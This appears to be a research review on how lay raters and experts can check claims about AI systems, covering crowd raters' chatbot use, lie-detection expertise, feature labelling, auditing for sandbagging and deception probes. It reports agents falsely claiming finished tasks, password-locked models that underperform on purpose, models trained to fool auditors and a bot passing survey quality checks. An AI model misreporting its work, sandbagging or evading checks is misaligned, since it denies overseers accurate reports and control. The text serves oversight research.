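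People wrote just as many notes for the hard posts, but fewer people rated those notes. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid effort, though harder posts also got notes with fewer sources, which may have put some raters off. Participants barely agreed about which posts were hard, so the true effect of difficulty could be larger than measured. The hard posts were also more believable. A project that lets raters skip items can expect the same gap, so it should assign claims and pay for the time difficult ones take.

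These volunteers have some expert help, since their notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers (*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, 2025).

### Raters who use AI to do the work

A rater who pastes a claim into a chatbot replaces a human check on AI with another AI's answer. Raters who do this may also stop being independent of each other. If three of five raters consult the same model and it gives them all the same answer, that answer will always win the majority vote. If the raters and the model are each right 70% of the time, the majority will then be right 70% of the time, compared with 84% if all five had answered independently.

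How often this happens depends on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who repeatedly copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rating above 98%. They could not confirm who had used AI. Some people on Mechanical Turk may have reported using it because they were clicking at random. Nobody on Prolific reported using it, including the people flagged for copying and pasting.

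Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers who study language technology and related subjects. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

AI agents might also complete surveys with no person involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing checks in a single survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that watches for fakes. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about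 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool, which outsiders can't test. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific, and Rothschild has advised it. Even so, the low figures differ little from Xu and Malkin's result for Prolific, and both studies found Mechanical Turk far worse.

The available countermeasures help to different degrees:

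- **Asking people not to use AI.** Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked, compared with 4 of 50 they didn't ask. This costs nothing, though the difference could be chance.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.
- **Asking comprehension questions.** Only 67% of flagged participants got an easy one right, compared with 91% of the others. An AI model would have answered it correctly, so they had probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest.
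- **Using a video check.** Participants type four numbers that appear one after another in a short video. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of people on Prolific passed and only 17% of AI agents did. The check can't stop a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot about the claims.
- **Recruiting in two stages.** Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend a broad first study, followed by a main study open only to those who gave good data in the first.

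Most of this evidence concerns written answers. A rater who only has to click "true" or "false" can show a chatbot a screenshot and leave almost no trace. To detect this, a project can ask for a short typed reason on some items and record how people type it. It can also include gold items that popular chatbots get wrong. If one rater keeps making a chatbot's mistakes and others with similar backgrounds don't, that rater is probably asking the chatbot.

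### Modelling what raters wrongly believe

Sometimes researchers know what raters are likely to get wrong. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose using that knowledge to interpret the raters' feedback instead of discarding it. They begin with a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked as if it was grasping the ball, so it got a good score. A developer who knows that the rater believed the ball was in the hand can conclude that the rater wanted the robot to grasp the ball, and reward the robot for actually doing so.

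Lang and Forré describe behavior by its features, here meaning properties that people care about. They assume that an evaluator's score is

sum over all features of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much the evaluator values it)

The behavior's real value is the same sum, calculated from its actual features instead of the ones the evaluator believes it has. Suppose the evaluator cares about grasping and speed, and gives 5 to a video of a quick movement that looks like a grasp and 4 to a video of a slow grasp. The evaluator must then value grasping at 4 and speed at 1. If the hand in the first video was only in front of the ball, without grasping it, the movement was really worth 1.

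Without the second video, the developer would know only that grasping and speed were worth 5 together. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across all their observations, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

The proposal could explain why raters approve when the model says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. If they believe the report is honest, their approval shows that they value honest reports, but it doesn't show that this one was honest. The developer can correct their score only by already knowing how the model added the numbers, so the method can help developers learn what people want but can't verify claims. A pilot could still use the idea by asking raters what they think the model did before they judge its report, which would separate raters who reject honest reports from those who fail to recognize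 a false one.

The work is theoretical and includes no experiments. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes. They suggest that an AI model's internal features might stand in for those beliefs if a simple mathematical translation connects the two. Someone would then have to check that the features match what people believe, which is another claim about what happens inside a model.

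## Which claims need experts

If a pilot shows that lay raters are bad at judging a certain kind of claim, experts can judge those claims instead, but experts are scarce and aren't always better. Expertise helps when the expert has learned something relevant to the claim, or knows which experiment would settle it and can run it. In Levy and colleagues' test of reasoning texts, people with a technical background did no better than anyone else.

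### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often right. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns that point to the right answer, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them.

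Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions. They could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because the events were too complex to predict.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Researchers who study a model's features get milder misleading feedback if they check their labels only against the strongest examples.

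Judgements about AI models meet the two conditions to very different degrees:

| Judgement | Are there regular patterns to learn? | Is there quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program contains a common bug | Yes | Yes, if someone runs the right test. |
| What a feature responds to | For some features | Only if someone tests the label on new inputs. |
| Which reasoning step changed the answer | Possibly, but they may differ between models. | Only if someone alters the step and reruns the model. |
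| Whether the model meant to deceive | Nobody knows. | No |

Someone could read transcripts for years without getting the relevant kind of practice, because nobody told them which of their judgements were wrong. Specialists can learn to label deception consistently, as Cai and colleagues' specialists did, but they can do so without getting that feedback.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that expertise is usually uneven. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Likewise, a researcher who is skilled at intervening on features may have no special ability to judge a model's intentions from its words. The researcher's confidence isn't a reliable sign of which judgments are skilled, since Kahneman and Klein found that people can't reliably tell their skilled intuitions from their mistaken ones.

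### Professional lie detectors and frequent chatbot users

In lie detection, people have less skill than their job titles suggest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of hundreds of experiments in which people judged whether others were lying. On average, they were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies.

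In 19 of the studies, professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists assessed the same statements as non-professionals. The professionals had no advantage, and the tiny difference favored the non-professionals. Across all the studies, professionals averaged 54.5% accuracy and non-professionals 53.3%, but most of that gap disappeared after Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the studies. Professionals seemed somewhat more suspicious, accepting 52% of statements as true, while non-professionals accepted 56%.

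Lie detection probably meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A police officer who believes a liar may never find out, and the signs of lying are weak. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 3,653 automated lie classifiers with an average accuracy of 74.4%. The classifiers and the people judged different statements, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Still, Kahneman and Klein would expect software to do better than people when the signs are weak, because it applies the same rule every time.

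All of this research is about lies told by people, so it doesn't estimate how well an expert would recognize deception by an AI model, which has no face or voice and may not have any human habits that give it away. It does show that expert panels need testing as much as lay panels do.

Practice made far more difference in a study of AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers to decide whether a person or an AI model had written each nonfiction article. Each batch contained 30 human-written and 30 AI-written articles, and every AI-written article had the same title as a human-written one. The table shows the results for the first batch.

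| Annotators | AI articles they flagged | Human articles they flagged | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who didn't use AI models for writing | 57% | 52% | 4.03 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 3% | 4.39 |

The first group was about as accurate as guessing but nearly as confident as the second. Across five batches, the majority vote of the frequent users was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles, even though two of the batches used text that the researchers had altered to avoid detection.

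The frequent users had no training for the task, and the researchers never told them which answers were right. They had probably gotten that feedback from their ordinary work, because someone who asks a chatbot for drafts every day knows which text came from the chatbot. They had learned which words models overuse, whereas the other group suspected any fancy word. Only nine people took part, but luck is unlikely to explain the frequent users' accuracy. The researchers found one excellent annotator by chance, then recruited four more people with similar habits, and all four did about as well.

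Skill at spotting AI articles can also fail to carry over to newer models. One of the five frequent users caught 87% to 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, which came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's newer o1-pro, the same person caught 17%, and then none after the researchers prompted the model to make its writing seem more human. The other four still did well, so the failure didn't show in the majority vote. A project that relies on raters' experience with models has to retest the raters when the models change.

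For claims about AI cognition, these results suggest recruiting people who have made many predictions about models and seen how they turned out, regardless of their degrees. Raters could get that practice by predicting how an edit to a prompt will change a model's output and then seeing the measured result. It is unknown whether this would make them good at predicting. It could work only for claims that someone can test, because raters would get no feedback on the others.

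### Experts who scored below the software

Experts should be well suited to labelling features, since they can test a label before settling on it. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, from three sources. The first was Delphi, a standard automated tool that prompts an AI model to describe a feature from texts that activate it. The second was an AI agent that could also test its guesses and strengthen or weaken the feature. The third was human interpretability experts, who used Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, to test prompts and steer the model.

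| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best score on only one feature. But none of these scores directly measures whether an explanation is true. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature (detection) and whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). The scores therefore measure how useful an explanation is to that model. On the third score, which the average includes, all three sources were within two points of each other.

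One feature responded to phrases such as "so far". Delphi's explanation named only that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activated the feature, but it scored 59%. For another feature, the human expert described its effect on the model's output, predicting a word related to applications, and that explanation scored 55%. Delphi described the input instead and scored 85.5%. About 15% of the features Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were easier to explain by their effect on the output, and the automated methods described these features wrongly.

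Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better by the criteria they had set, such as covering weak activations and edge cases. But the experts had written them to meet those criteria, so this isn't an independent test. Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features have no clean one-sentence description, which would limit every method's score. Some of the human explanations may also have been accurate but too complicated to use, and a lay rater might have struggled with them just as the AI model did.

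Expert labels aren't necessarily correct just because experts wrote them, but a low automated score doesn't prove them wrong. A fairer comparison would include weak activations and texts chosen as likely counterexamples to each label. It would also score claims about output separately, by changing the feature and reading what the model writes. If experts had found effects that the software missed, their labels should score higher on that test.

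### How a non-expert can choose between experts

A manager with no technical training may have to choose between two experts who disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could make that choice rationally and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

| Evidence | What a novice can look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. | A polished speaker can seem better informed. |
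| Agreement | Most other experts take the same side. | They may all be repeating one person's view. |
| Credentials | Other experts have certified or rated this one. | The whole field may share a bias. |
| Interests | One expert would gain from a particular answer. | Both experts may have something to gain. |
| Track record | The expert has often been right before. | Novices rarely have the record in front of them. |

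Experts' interests are fairly easy to check and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can find out whether the person vouching for an AI model works for the company that sells it. Relying on the number of experts on each side is trickier. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument against it.

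Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice can check one, even though judging the expert's earlier answers seems to take expertise too, because some claims become easy to check later. For example, few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know.

An experiment on a model can let lay raters check a claim about its internals. It took expertise to predict that the model would answer Sacramento when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features, but anyone could read the answer afterwards. A project could record each expert's predictions for 50 such experiments and have lay raters score them against the results. If the predictions were yes-or-no, someone guessing would get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time. A good record on these experiments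 wouldn't show that an expert could judge a model's intentions, however.

Some useful experts may never have done the research themselves. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, fluency in its language gained through long conversation with the people who do that work. Collins, a sociologist, spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and could eventually argue with their project's director about noise in the detectors. He and Evans hold that someone with interactional expertise can make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's, though they call the strongest version of this idea a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

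If Evans and Collins are right, a regulator or journalist who had spent years talking with interpretability researchers could judge whether a paper used a fair control. Reading a few popular articles wouldn't be enough. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their earlier book, describes popular understanding as suitable only for settled science, which interpretability is not. Fluency in the field wouldn't help an outsider judge whether a model meant to deceive, because the researchers don't know how to judge that either.

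### What an expert audit requires

In some cases, access to the system matters more than training. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), 20 AI researchers interacted for two weeks with AI agents that could send email and run commands. Several times, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. For example, an agent might report that it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. An expert who saw only the agent's message could not have known the report was false, while a lay rater with a list of the remaining files could have.

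Finding what a model hides is much harder, even for experts with good access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game between two teams of three or four people. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its abilities, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. The red team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Two of them did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and their better results with the password proved that they still had the ability. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

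The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them. It worked in two phases:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Main methods | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts, and using probes to look for deception in the activations | Training the models on up to 16 correct answers per test and measuring how much they improved |
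| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In phase one, the blue team missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models, whose odd behavior looked suspicious. In phase two it caught the sandbagger it had missed, but it would have scored two out of five just by accusing every model. The work took 240 person-hours in all, or 48 per model, even though the team had prepared most of its techniques beforehand.

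Training on a single correct answer was enough to make both sandbaggers show their full ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove sandbagging. It was less useful for detecting sandbagging, because some honest models improved too. The game had only one blue team and a handful of models, so we can't infer from it how often experts succeed in general. It may also have been unusually hard, because the red team trained the models specifically to fool the auditors.

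The decoys made the test more informative because an auditor who suspected every model would wrongly accuse the honest ones. Taylor and colleagues note that an earlier auditing game, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, did not let the red team build honest models to tempt auditors into false accusations.

In real audits, no red team reveals the answer at the end. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's March 2026 review also drew on unpublished evidence from Anthropic and on METR's own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6. METR published and then updated its May 2026 review, which covered the risk that a model could automate AI research. It expected Anthropic to change its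 public report to match. Lay readers lack this access, so they couldn't repeat these reviews however carefully they read the published reports.

Experts with access to nonpublic evidence can still have doubts. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

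METR's doubt about the methods matters more than its best guess. If investigators would probably report a low risk whether the true risk was low or high, their finding is weak evidence, however expert they are. Readers of an expert review therefore need to know both what the reviewers concluded and how likely they would have been to notice if the opposite were true.

### Passing claims from lay raters to experts

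Most projects lack the resources for a METR-style review of every claim. They need a rule, set in advance, for which claims go from lay raters to experts. A simple rule is to send experts every claim that the lay raters reject.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and lay raters flag 70 of the false claims and 90 of the true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so experts review them | 70 | 90 | 160 |
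| Accepted | 30 | 810 | 840 |

Experts who review only the claims the raters flag have to read 160 claims instead of 1,000. Of the flagged claims, 44% are false, compared with 10% of all claims and 3.6% of those the raters accept. The raters' overall accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit. They are right about 88% of the claims, and accepting every claim would have scored 90%.

The rule also leaves 30 false claims among the 840 accepted ones, and experts can't tell how many there are from the claims they review. They see 70 false claims and 90 true ones, and would see the same if the lay raters had missed 300 false claims instead of 30. The only way to find out is to have experts check some of the accepted claims too.

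They have to choose those claims at random. If they pick the ones that look most doubtful, they may find more errors, but they won't be able to estimate how many remain. The size of the sample matters as well:

| Accepted claims that experts check | False claims they would find on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 | 23% |
| 84 | 3 | 4% |
| 200 | 7.1 | Less than 0.1% |

Finding no false claims in a sample of 40 would therefore be weak evidence that the lay raters missed few. If experts check 200 and find seven, the project can estimate that the lay raters missed between about 11 and 48 false claims in all. Since they caught 70, that means they catch between about 59% and 86% of false claims. The range is wide, but without the sample the project would have no estimate. The total is 360 expert reviews, still far fewer than 1,000.

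Random checks are an expensive way to find errors because they take 28 expert reviews for each false claim found. Flagging more claims may be cheaper. Suppose a project sends a claim to experts whenever any one of three lay raters doubts it, and this catches 90 false claims but also flags 300 true ones. Experts would review 390 claims, and only ten false ones would remain unflagged. The extra 230 reviews would catch 20 more false claims, or one for every 11.5 reviews. Whether the extra reviews are worth the money depends on how much harm a false claim would do. The project would still need the random sample to show that only about ten remained.

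These figures assume that the experts are always right. If they wrongly reject 5% of true claims, they will reject about ten of the 193 true claims in the sample of 200, as well as the seven false ones. The project would then estimate that the lay raters had missed about 71 false claims instead of 30. Experts need gold items too, and they shouldn't know whether the lay raters accepted or flagged a claim, since this could influence their judgement.

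Some claims, such as a claim that a control experiment was adequate, should go to experts regardless of how lay raters vote. A lay vote on such a claim adds little, and a unanimous "yes" might keep a serious error from reaching the experts who could recognize it. For claims about what a model intends or feels, experts should be able to answer that no available test can settle the question. Otherwise, escalation will make an expert's opinion look like fact.

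Checked claims can also be used to train lay raters. If raters promptly see the experts' results, along with the experiment that settled each claim, they get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. They should see results from the random sample as well as the flagged claims, because otherwise they would learn about their false alarms but not the false claims they missed.

### Using a lie detector to choose what experts see

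Software could also decide which cases deserve an expert. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this in training based on labelers' preferences, where a labeler who falls for a convincing lie teaches the model to lie. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers train a probe on the model's activations, using responses that they know to be truthful or deceptive.
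2. The probe scores each new response and flags those that look deceptive.
3. Flagged responses go to an expensive labeler who is better at preferring the truth. The rest go to a cheap, less reliable one.
4. The labels from both are used to train the model.

The method worked better on larger models. With the probe set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 14% for the largest (405 billion). The results were noisier when the probe caught fewer lies.

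The method failed when the probe was trained on a different kind of data. The table shows how this affects the experts' workload if 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive and the probe catches 90 of them. It applies the false-alarm rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured to the 900 honest responses.

| Model and training data for the probe | Honest responses flagged | Total that experts review |
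|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, same kind of data | 0.3% | 93 |
| Llama 70B, worst of two other datasets | 14% | 216 |
| Qwen 32B, same kind of data | 1.9% | 107 |
| Qwen 32B, worst of two other datasets | 67% | 693 |

In the last case, experts would have to read more than two thirds of the responses, and most of those would be honest. The probe also flagged many honest responses when it was trained on text by other models and tested on the model's own. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it flagged more than half of the honest responses when set to catch nearly all the lies.

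Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting flagged responses automatically, without an expensive labeler. This worked almost as well when false alarms were rare. When false alarms are common, it would penalize the model for many honest answers, with no labeler to catch the errors.

The main obstacle to using such a probe for claims about AI cognition is again the shortage of known examples of deception that resemble the real cases. In this study the lie was always recognizable from the conversation, so software that only read the text could have caught it, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it would have done better than the probe. They have not yet tested cases where the text gives a reader no way to spot the lie, which is where a probe would be most valuable.
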